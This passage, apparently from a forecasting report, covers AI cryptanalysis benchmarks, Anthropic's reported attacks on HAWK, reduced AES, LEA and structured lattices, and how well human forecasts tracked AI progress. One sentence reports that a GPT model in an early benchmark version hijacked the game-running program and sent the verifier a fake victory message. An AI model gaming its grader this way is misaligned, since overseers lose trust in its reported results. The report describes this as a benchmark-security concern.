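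With every variant counted separately, Mythos 5 had 119 successes in Tier 2 in the two-hour run and 164 in the longer one. It gained 57 and lost 12, and Fluri and colleagues attribute the losses to chance. In about 49 of the 57 new successes, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run and needed more time only to write, repair or finish running the attack. The extra hours sometimes also led to a better method. For the signature scheme MQDSS, the model found an attack in the short run that would take 45 hours of processor time, and in the long run it found one that is almost instant.

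Mythos 5 broke nine more schemes at full strength, but mostly through bugs in their code. The longer limit made it much better at completing attacks but hardly any better at finding flaws in strong designs. In some of the remaining failures, the model found a valid collision or recovered a key but never turned it into a working script. Fluri and colleagues think a little human help at that stage would raise the scores further. If so, a forecast of what experts can do with a model should be higher than the benchmark suggests.

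### AIMer, a control for memorisation

Nearly all the Tier 1 attacks are old and public, so they may be in a model's training data. Given FEAL-4, a textbook example of a cipher, Claude models named the standard attack almost immediately. The instructions tell models not to recall known solutions, but this may only lead them to present a remembered attack as a new derivation. On the TRIAD scheme, Mythos 5 wrote that known attacks existed but that it had to work from first principles.

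AIMer, a Korean post-quantum signature scheme, offers a way to check. Alex Biryukov, Pablo García Fernández and Aleksei Udovenko posted an efficient attack on it in May 2026. The tested models' disclosed training cutoffs are all January 2026 or earlier, so the attack should not have been in their training data.

The attack applies when the same secret is used with many *initialization vectors* (IVs), public values that vary the calculation. The attacker gets more equations about the secret from each IV, so the task is harder with fewer IVs. The simplest approach is *linearization*, which replaces each product of unknowns with a new unknown. For example, x + y + xy = 1 becomes linear if the attacker treats xy as a third unknown. These replacements add many unknowns, so the attacker needs many equations.

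Biryukov and colleagues can do this with about 109 IVs. Their main contribution is a different method, which keeps the secret as a single unknown and reduces the equations to one polynomial in it. That method takes under a minute with 127 IVs, about an hour with 15 and about 33 hours with 11.

Fluri and colleagues gave six models the task with five different limits on the number of IVs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recovered the secret with no limit, and Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 did so with limits of 150 and 25. No model succeeded with a limit of 15 or 11. Every successful attempt used linearization, and no model reproduced the published main method at any limit, even where it would have been the most efficient.

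Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 also used a trick that is not in the paper, so they were not simply repeating something they had read. They combined equations in pairs so that some terms cancelled, which cut the number of IVs needed to about 24. Yet both failed when they had unlimited IVs, although they could have ignored the extra ones and succeeded the same way. Success evidently depended on which approach a model happened to take, and often on whether it wrote its own solver or used a general mathematics package that ran out of memory.

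AIMer is only one scheme, and Fluri and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Still, AIMer is the part of Tier 1 that most resembles research, because experts had recently found a new idea that the models had not seen. The models improved on the elementary method but did not find that idea. For forecasting discoveries, this result is probably more informative than the 86% on Tier 1 as a whole.

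### Its value as a forecasting tool

The benchmark's main strength is that it separates attacks that work from attacks that only look convincing. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, a blog post by a cryptography researcher, warns that an apparent new result from a model may not be real. Running the attack shows whether it works, provided that the software that runs and scores the test is secure. In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that runs the games and sent the verifier a fake victory message, which the verifier accepted.

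Attacks that need too much computation to run earn no points, so the improved attack on seven-round AES that Anthropic announced in the same month would not score. Fluri and colleagues suggest restating the security games in a proof language so that a program could also check theoretical attacks. Until someone does that, the scores can support forecasts only of practical attacks.

The benchmark also could not have forecast the first major discoveries. Anthropic announced its attacks on AES and on the signature scheme HAWK on 28 July 2026, and presented CryptanalysisBench alongside them as a tool for others to study the same ability. Mythos Preview, the model behind both attacks, has no published score on the benchmark. To test whether the benchmark can predict discoveries, researchers will have to compare its 2026 scores with attacks that models find later.

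They will also need access to the strongest models, which they may not get. The safeguards of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests, and Fluri and colleagues could include Mythos 5 only because some of them work at Anthropic. If a series includes only the models that can be tested, its scores could stay flat while the best models improve. Developers can test their own systems, and MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has published a research post on practical cryptanalysis with one of its internal models. But outsiders can't repeat such tests until they have access to the model.

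Three of the eight people behind CryptanalysisBench work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first, and another Anthropic model designed most of the weakened variants. A program decides whether an attack works, so the team had little room to favour a model in the scoring. But choosing the schemes, setting the time limit and sorting successes into design flaws and bugs all involve judgement, so a replication by an independent team would be valuable.

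The scores are also hard to extrapolate. Tier 1 has almost no room left, with 47 of 49 schemes broken in the longer test. Tier 2 has much more room, but nobody knows the highest attainable score because some of its schemes may have no practical attack. In FrontierMath, a wrong assumption about that limit was enough to spoil a forecast. The most useful figure to follow may be the number of hard variants that a model breaks by attacking the design, since it is about eight for Mythos 5 and about one for each of the others. The automatic score does not include this number because people have to read the transcripts to count it.

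## Reported attacks on HAWK, reduced AES and structured lattices

In July 2026, alongside CryptanalysisBench, Anthropic announced attacks on two targets that specialists had studied for years. One weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that was then a candidate in NIST's contest, and the other speeds up the best attack on AES with seven of its ten rounds. In November the company announced a quantum algorithm for some of the structured lattice problems behind two current standards. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a small key, but the AES and lattice attacks are only theoretical, which makes them much harder to check.

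### How HAWK hides a lattice

A *lattice* is an infinite set of regularly spaced points, like the corners of the tiles on an endless floor. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) gives the example of all the points one can reach by adding and subtracting copies of the vectors (3, 2) and (1, 4). Such a pair is called a *basis*, and every lattice like this one has infinitely many. The vectors (19, 26) and (4, 6) produce the same points, but they are long and nearly parallel, which makes it hard to see that the lattice contains the short vector (2, −2), equal to 2 × (19, 26) − 9 × (4, 6). Anyone can find this vector by hand in two dimensions, but in many hundreds of dimensions no known method can find very short vectors from a basis of long, nearly parallel ones in a feasible time. Lattice-based cryptography relies on this difficulty.

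HAWK uses this difficulty in an unusual way. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, the scheme starts with a very regular lattice and hides it through a transformation. An invented version in two dimensions shows the idea. The regular lattice consists of all points with whole-number coordinates, and the owner's private key is the basis (5, 3) and (3, 2). The public key gives only the squared lengths of these vectors, 34 and 13, and their product, 5 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 21. From these numbers anyone can calculate the squared length of x copies of one vector plus y copies of the other:

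$$34x^2 + 42xy + 13y^2$$

To sign a message, the owner turns it into a target point and uses the private coordinates to find a lattice point close to it. Anyone can use the formula to check that the distance is small. An attacker who wants the private key can look for a combination of length 1, because only points one step along an axis have that length. In this example, x = 2 and y = −3 give the point (1, 0). With a real key, the attacker has to search in hundreds of dimensions.

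### The missing symmetry

Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already described a possible shortcut. It needs an *automorphism*, a transformation that moves a lattice's points but leaves the lattice as a whole unchanged. Replacing every point with its opposite is an automorphism of any lattice, but it doesn't help an attacker. In the example, changing the sign of only the second coordinate is also an automorphism. In terms of the private basis, this flip turns (5, 3) into 19(5, 3) − 30(3, 2) and (3, 2) into 12(5, 3) − 19(3, 2). It leaves a point x(5, 3) + y(3, 2) in place only if 3x + 2y = 0, which gives the multiples of (1, 0). An attacker who knew the numbers 19, 30 and 12 could therefore find a hidden axis by solving one simple equation.

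Van Gent and Pulles showed that an attacker with such a symmetry for a large lattice would still have to find a short vector, but in a lattice with roughly half as many dimensions (The Hacker News, 2026). They said at the time that this did not affect HAWK, because nobody had a suitable symmetry. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one.

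The number of operations needed to find short vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the exponent. HAWK's designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, as a challenge for attackers. The expected number of operations needed to recover its key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion operations a second, the time would fall from 585 years to less than five minutes, although real lattice operations are slower.

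The new attack still takes exponential time, so it cannot break HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the versions intended for use, in practice. But users would have to double the size of their keys to get the promised security. Efficiency was HAWK's main attraction, and its designers withdrew it from the NIST process. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that the scheme is not completely broken, but that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. The withdrawal strongly confirms the attack, since the designers had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in it.

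### How much the model added

Anthropic ran Mythos Preview as several agents that could exchange messages, run programs and read published papers. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software library to use for checks. Two agents worked on the decisive idea. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to exploit it, and after more messages both agreed that they had an attack. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

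Thomas Espitau, a cryptographer at the security company PQShield who has published research on HAWK, told Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems* that the attack may be the most significant cryptanalytic result of the year. He described the symmetry as the last piece of a puzzle researchers had been assembling. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. If that person had not heard about Claude's attack, the model was only a few days ahead of human researchers.

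Ducas thinks the last step is often easier because researchers already know where they want to go. Finding the right direction is harder, and van Gent and Pulles had found it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, similarly sees no fundamentally new mathematics in the attack, only a more thorough use of tools cryptographers already had.

Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, agrees about the tools but thinks the model's success mainly shows how thin the review of post-quantum candidates is. She estimates that perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine a given candidate, and the model found something they had missed in two years.

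Public test scores would not have helped a forecaster predict the attack on HAWK. Anthropic told the designers about it in June, before CryptanalysisBench was released, and the best-known scores for Mythos Preview were for breaking into software. Even the benchmark's later results would have made a forecaster too cautious. The models it tested found new design flaws in only two full-strength schemes, neither of which was still in a contest. But they had at most 16 hours for each scheme, while the HAWK search took 60 hours and cost more than 300 times what Epoch AI allowed for an Erdős problem.

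HAWK also had an unusual weakness, because attackers could learn exactly what to look for from a published theorem. In the simple model, its difficulty was probably well below that of a typical scheme still in the contest. A lattice specialist could have guessed this from the literature, but not from a benchmark score. It is also unclear how many other schemes would have resisted the same effort, because Anthropic's announcement describes the successes and gives no count of failed searches.

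### A faster attack on seven-round AES

The AES attack uses an old method called *meet-in-the-middle*. Suppose a message passes through two simple ciphers in turn, each with 1,000 possible keys. Trying every pair of keys takes a million attempts. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can do better:

1. Encrypt the message with each of the 1,000 keys of the first cipher and store the results in a table.
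2. Decrypt the final text with each of the 1,000 keys of the second cipher, and look up each result in the table.
3. A match in the middle gives both keys. (If several pairs match, another message will tell them apart.)

This takes about 2,000 steps instead of a million, but the attacker has to store a table with 1,000 entries.

AES is a single cipher, so attackers cannot divide its key so neatly. Instead, they fill the table with *fingerprints*, which describe how a family of related messages can look in the middle of the cipher. They then guess parts of the key, work from the outside towards the middle, calculate a fingerprint and look it up. In the strongest earlier attack of this kind, the attacker had to try 256 values at one stage and look up the result for each.

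Mythos Preview designed a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so one lookup is enough. As a much simpler example, if somebody adds the same unknown number to 7, 12 and 20, the gaps between the results are always 5 and 8, so an attacker can look at the gaps instead of trying every possible number. AES needs a more complicated calculation, which the model called a Möbius Bridge. Each fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings to compensate. Overall, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how one measures the running time.

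The attack is still far from practical. The attacker needs the defender to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice under the same secret key. A million machines, each performing a billion encryptions a second, would need more than a billion years for that step alone.

Sources can disagree about which attack on seven rounds is best because they may or may not count the 2^105 messages as work. An attack requires data (the messages the defender has to encrypt), time (the attacker's own operations) and memory, and cryptanalysts can often reduce one of these by increasing another. A version known since 2013 keeps all three below 2^100, which fits the figure of roughly 2^100 that Fluri and colleagues list. Anthropic started from a version that needs more data but smaller tables. If that version takes about 2^99 operations, a gain of 200 to 800 times reduces the attacker's own work to between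 2^89 and 2^91, which is a record for time. But counting the defender's encryptions as well gives a total of at least 2^105, and by that measure the 2013 version still requires less work.

### A model that first refused to try

At first, Mythos Preview did not seriously try to improve the known attacks on AES. Its early runs ended with reports that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. The Anthropic researcher told it that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a good deal of prompting. In response, the model rewrote its harness to search for new ideas and soon found some that helped against six-round AES. The researcher then asked why it didn't try seven rounds.

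Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three substantive messages. A few hours in, the model was still looking for simple attacks, and the researcher told it to work like a top scientist and find new ones. The next morning it tried to switch to another cipher, and the researcher insisted on AES and on a publishable result. That night the researcher repeated that easy results were not the aim. None of the messages contained any cryptography. The Möbius Bridge appeared three days later. The attack reached its published form a few days after that, by which point the model had produced a total of a billion tokens. Developing it cost about $100,000, as the HAWK attack had.

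Checking the attack took longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers, neither a cryptography expert, needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, and together spent several hundred hours learning the field, verifying the claim and writing the paper. Anthropic also consulted academics. The paper, by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, had not gone through peer review, according to Live Science. Nobody can run the attack, so the speed-up is estimated by counting operations, and it could be smaller if the count missed some. The estimate already ranges from 200 to 800 depending on how the operations are counted.

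No test in use at the time would have supported a forecast of this result. FrontierMath grades final answers and CryptanalysisBench grades attacks that run, so neither would have measured an improvement to a theoretical attack. The model's early reports would have misled a forecaster, because they described the task as hopeless about a week before the model completed it. A model may therefore score zero on an open problem only because it gave up. The instructions in CryptanalysisBench reduce this risk, but forecasters using other tests should check the prompts.

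### LEA, Serpent and less-studied ciphers

After these results, Anthropic tried other ciphers. The Lightweight Encryption Algorithm (LEA) is an international standard for devices with little computing power. It has 24 rounds, and the best earlier attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found an attack that recovers the key on an ordinary desktop computer using fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages, about 17 gigabytes of data. The announcement gives the running time as under an hour in one place and a few hours in another.

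Eight processor cores that each perform a billion operations a second complete about 2^45 operations in an hour. By that estimate, the LEA attack takes around two trillion times fewer operations than the earlier one. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the Serpent cipher. Its improvements on the Salsa20 cipher and on the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 were less than tenfold.

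| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack by Mythos Preview | Practical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a challenge size | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations | yes |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | about 2^99 operations, 2^105 messages | 200 to 800 times fewer operations, 2^105 messages | no |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 operations, 2^98 message pairs | under 2^30 messages, an hour or a few hours | yes |
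| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | over 2^90 decryptions, 2^70 message pairs | a full key, at a cost not yet stated | yes |

Anthropic had not published the LEA and Serpent attacks in full when it announced them in July. For LEA, it still had to work out exactly how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover and whether the method extends to 14 rounds. But it was more confident in the LEA attack than in the AES one, because it could choose a random key and check that the program recovered it. Outsiders can run the same test only once they have the code.

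The gain on LEA is billions of times larger than the gain on AES, which has probably received more attention than any other cipher. This fits Faux's view of what models will be good for. She cares less about whether a model can beat the best lattice theorist on one problem than about what happens when someone applies roughly expert-level analysis to several thousand ciphers that nobody has had time to examine. But the sample is only four ciphers and schemes, all selected by one company, and researchers were actively studying HAWK when the model weakened it.

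The LEA result is also close to what CryptanalysisBench's challenge set is meant to measure. Running Mythos Preview on that set before the model attacked LEA would have been a fair test of the benchmark as a forecasting tool.

### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main one concerns the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that NIST published in 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a shared key, and ML-DSA creates and checks digital signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

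Both standards rely on a problem called *learning with errors* (LWE). Suppose the secret numbers are a = 3 and b = 5, and we calculate with remainders on division by 17. Then 2a + 4b and 7a + b both equal 26, which leaves a remainder of 9. Anyone who has both equations can find a and b with school algebra. But if the owner of the secret adds a small error to each result and publishes 10 and 8 instead, the equations are only approximately true, and the algebra gives wrong answers. An attacker can still try all the possibilities when there are two unknowns, but no known attack is feasible when there are hundreds.

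Such a system needs a very large table of coefficients, so practical schemes use *structured* lattices. Each block of coefficients consists of one row and shifted copies of it, with some signs changed. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, a row has 256 numbers, which determine all 65,536 in the block. This makes keys much smaller, but the regular pattern may help an attacker. The row length is the *degree*, n, and the number of blocks along each side of the table is the *rank*, k. ML-KEM-512, the smallest version, has a rank of 2, because 2 × 256 = 512.

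Anthropic's algorithm solves some structured versions of LWE on a quantum computer in *quasi-polynomial* time. The time that an algorithm needs is polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2^n. Quasi-polynomial growth lies in between, for instance 2 raised to the power (log₂ n)³. This invented example compares it with an exponential method:

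| Size n | Exponential method, 2^n | Quasi-polynomial method, 2^((log₂ n)³) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,000 |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 | 2^4,096 |

The quasi-polynomial method is far faster for very large problems but far slower at size 256. Anthropic's algorithm follows the same general pattern, with different numbers. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations (a 302-digit number) to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best previously known attacks are also infeasible, but they require much less computation.

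Stronger versions of the standards add blocks, which raises the rank but leaves the degree at 256. The algorithm's advantage comes from a growing degree, so these versions are no closer to the sizes at which it has an advantage. If somebody enlarged the schemes by lengthening the rows instead, their security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

### How cryptographers checked the lattice results

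Anthropic released Lean proofs of the 132 main statements in the papers. AI also helped write the Lean code, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* (2026). Lean's kernel has accepted the proofs, but Anthropic leaves it to readers to judge whether the formal statements match those in the papers. Even a faithful proof covers only the mathematics, and Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that it does not necessarily establish the security implications people attach to it. Determining what an algorithm means for ML-KEM requires estimating the computing resources it would need at the actual key sizes.

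The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which 21 cryptographers formed in November, assessed the attack. IT之家's *松口气* (2026) lists the members, who include several leading lattice specialists, such as Chris Peikert and Daniele Micciancio, as well as Green. The group is independent of Anthropic, although the company sent its results to several members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. In its initial assessment, the group called the scale of the attack "galactic" and found no practical threat to the standards. It used assumptions that favour the attacker when comparing the required computation with 2^1000, so the attack may require even more computation than estimated.

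The group expects others to improve the algorithm, and it sees the key question as whether improvements will make the standards easier to break in their current form. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because delay would leave people with older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the group also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery cannot break everything at once.

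Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), and called the result a limited signal that somebody could find further weaknesses. The other three papers raised its confidence in *unstructured* lattices, which lack the repeating pattern and need larger keys. The company also reported that its search had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. AI companies rarely announce negative results like this, which would be very useful for forecasting but mean little unless readers know how much effort went into the search. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* concludes that laboratories will have to share what they tried, what withstood the attempts and how much work each one took. It also cites Keegan Ryan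 of the security company Trail of Bits, who says that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they are meant for don't exist yet.

Many people had expected something much worse. On the Friday before the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis was coming and would not endanger deployed systems. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic engineer then posted a link to the Review Group's website, and people began to speculate that AI had broken the encryption in everyday use. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had let the fear spread. The public had a correct hint that a discovery was near but badly misjudged what kind it would be, and benchmark scores could easily lead to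 the same mistake.

Test scores did little to predict the lattice result, since FrontierMath's hardest tier no longer separated the best models and CryptanalysisBench cannot score an attack that nobody can run. Other discoveries were more informative. Models had produced proofs of famous conjectures that autumn, and people were already working towards quantum attacks on lattice problems. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025) solved a quantum problem related to LWE in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem*. *A Peer-Reviewed CRYPTO 2026 Paper Just Gave ML-KEM's Foundation a New Quantum Target* (2026) describes a 2026 proof by Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng that the structured form of LWE is equivalent to a structured variant of that problem. Anthropic's algorithm may not use either result, but a specialist who followed this work would have had more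 reason to expect a quasi-polynomial algorithm than someone who followed test scores.

### Comparable results from other developers

Anthropic reported all of these attacks itself, so the record depends on what one company chose to look for and publish. The nearest result from another developer is a theorem rather than an attack. On 26 October OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which one sets switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. If the hypothesis is true, the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of switches. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the model found a faster method on 16 October and that OpenAI had checked the proof in Lean by the next day.

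The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. They asked people not to treat their involvement as certification.

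Within hours, Anthropic announced that its own model had reached a nearly identical refutation on the same day in October. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* quotes Impagliazzo as saying the coincidence completely shocked him. Unless something had prompted both companies to try the problem at that time, the timing suggests that their best models had similar abilities in this kind of theoretical work. If so, OpenAI's models could probably have found attacks like Anthropic's if the company had spent a similar amount looking for them.

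IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation and run on ordinary computers. They are slightly *subexponential*, so the computation they require grows a little more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. Like the quantum algorithm, they are a theoretical advance, and a slower growth rate alone doesn't mean an attack needs less computation at the lattice sizes in use.

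Other comparable work is less dramatic. Infosecurity Magazine reports a 23 November paper in which AI helped improve the efficiency of a theoretical quantum attack on RSA, the older encryption standard. Cryptographers already expected a large enough quantum computer to break RSA, so the improvement affects how large that computer has to be. Naskrecki's project found flaws in eight published constructions, though none as prominent as HAWK.

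No other company's model has produced an attack like the one on HAWK, but this is weak evidence that those models can't find one. Outside researchers often can't try, because the safeguards on models such as GPT-5.6 block cryptanalysis and few researchers have $100,000 to spend on a single target.

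## Forecasts by people, and deciding when models reach expert level

People's forecasts might succeed where extrapolation from test scores fails, because people can use specialist knowledge. For example, a lattice specialist who knew van Gent and Pulles's theorem could have guessed that HAWK was vulnerable, which no curve fitted to test scores would have shown. Since 2021, several groups have collected dated forecasts of AI progress and compared them with what happened.

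### Early forecasts of mathematics scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had built the MATH benchmark, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the record score on 30 June of each of the next four years. The record then was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, so the record nearly reached the four-year forecast in the first year.

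Google released that result on the day the forecast resolved. If the forecast had resolved a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, it would have been too high. When scores rise in jumps, a single deadline can make a forecaster seem much more or less accurate than they are.

In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the next round of forecasts, including his own from July 2022. The record in June 2023 was 69.6%, slightly less than he had expected. His rules did not allow models to use a calculator. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3%, so the rule about tools made a difference of almost 15 points.

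The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were *superforecasters*, who have an excellent record on general forecasting questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The experts had given the eventual MATH result a probability of 21.4%, and the superforecasters 9.3%. For an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

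Across the four AI benchmarks FRI scored, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. The same general improvement in language models raised all four scores, so these underestimates are not independent. The participants were too optimistic about carbon removal, however. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million.

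Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but FRI found no evidence that even the median beat the trend rule. FRI notes that simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where five benchmarks would stand at the end of the year. Most who took part worked or had studied in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

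| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI announced o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

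Forecasters predicted the published FrontierMath score almost exactly, but about a third of the problems probably had fatal errors. If so, a score of 40.7% on all the problems was about 61% on the sound ones, and everybody, including Epoch AI, had underestimated the skill behind it.

The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, the security benchmark. Some participants expected companies to hide high scores for fear of alarming the public, and others said only that the tasks looked hard. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made bolder forecasts for individual benchmarks than others but were about equally accurate, so a forecaster's general view of AI is a poor guide to their accuracy.

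Two betting markets on FrontierMath, both with few participants, show how unstable such forecasts can be. In July 2025, traders in *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* put the chance of that score by the end of 2026 at about 57%. In December, traders in *Before what year will AI achieve 85% or higher score* put the chance of a slightly higher score by the same date at only 27%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers in June 2026, so the later market was further off despite having five more months of information. The 87% score came from the corrected problems, and with the original answer key perhaps no model could have reached either 80% or 85%.

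FRI now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In November and December 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately after the survey closed.

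The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader of FRI's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two and 33% means five. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, but together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. Chance alone would move a score of 33% on 15 problems by about 12 points either way, so the miss is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Still, the error was in the same direction as those on MATH, the olympiad and Cybench.

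The panel's spring 2026 survey covered METR's time horizons and human-level AI in general. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects human-level AI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Nobody will be able to score that forecast soon, and FRI found no correlation in its tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and views on long-term risk.

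Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that the blog's author made in mid-January. The author gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, and in July several systems did so with perfect scores. By August, AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of the author's expectations, but no AI was publicly known to have organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, which the author had also given an 80% chance. The author had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and thinks this made them easier for AI.

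Some forecasts clearly overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. It later concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025, and that the speed-up in late 2025 was roughly what it had assumed for early that year. Steinhardt's first group was also too optimistic about image recognition under deliberate attack. It predicted 70.4% accuracy, but the best result was 66.6%.

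Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on mathematics and programming tests that a program can mark, and have more often overestimated progress in reliability and practical usefulness. Revenue is an exception, as the 421 participants in the 2025 survey expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Cryptanalysis has features of both groups, because a program can check whether a practical attack works, but experts have to judge whether it matters.

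### Forecasts about open problems

Forecasts of discoveries are rarer than forecasts of scores, and whether they count as correct depends more on how the question is worded. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from FRI's panel of 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

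Within about a year of that report, OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a panel of five mathematicians from the relevant field decides whether AI "substantially assisted". For the Riemann proof, the panel would almost certainly decide that it did, given Alpöge's account of Claude's part in it.

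Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a stricter question and could stay open for years. It requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, but only 17 people had taken part. The Riemann proof probably doesn't meet the first condition, because Alpöge steered the work. The Navier–Stokes proof more plausibly meets it, but the paper would still have to pass peer review.

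The prediction market *Benchmark Gap #4* let people bet on how many months would pass between a single model scoring at least 95% on miniF2F, MATH and the science part of MMLU, and an AI earning the credit of a first author on a mathematics paper. The expected gap was 37 months. It's unclear when any single model met the starting condition, but ByteDance reported that it had saturated miniF2F in July 2025, and 37 months from then would be August 2028. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture came ten months after July 2025.

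That disproof would still not settle the bet, because the AI must also have contributed significantly to deciding what to prove. People chose the target in all the famous results of 2026. The traders' date may therefore turn out to be right for research that includes choosing the problem, even though the proofs came years earlier.

The January predictions on Planned Obsolescence raised a similar difficulty. The author gave a 20% chance that in 2026 AI would write from scratch a paper good enough to publish at a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August the author thought AI had met the mathematical standard, but readers objected that models couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone.

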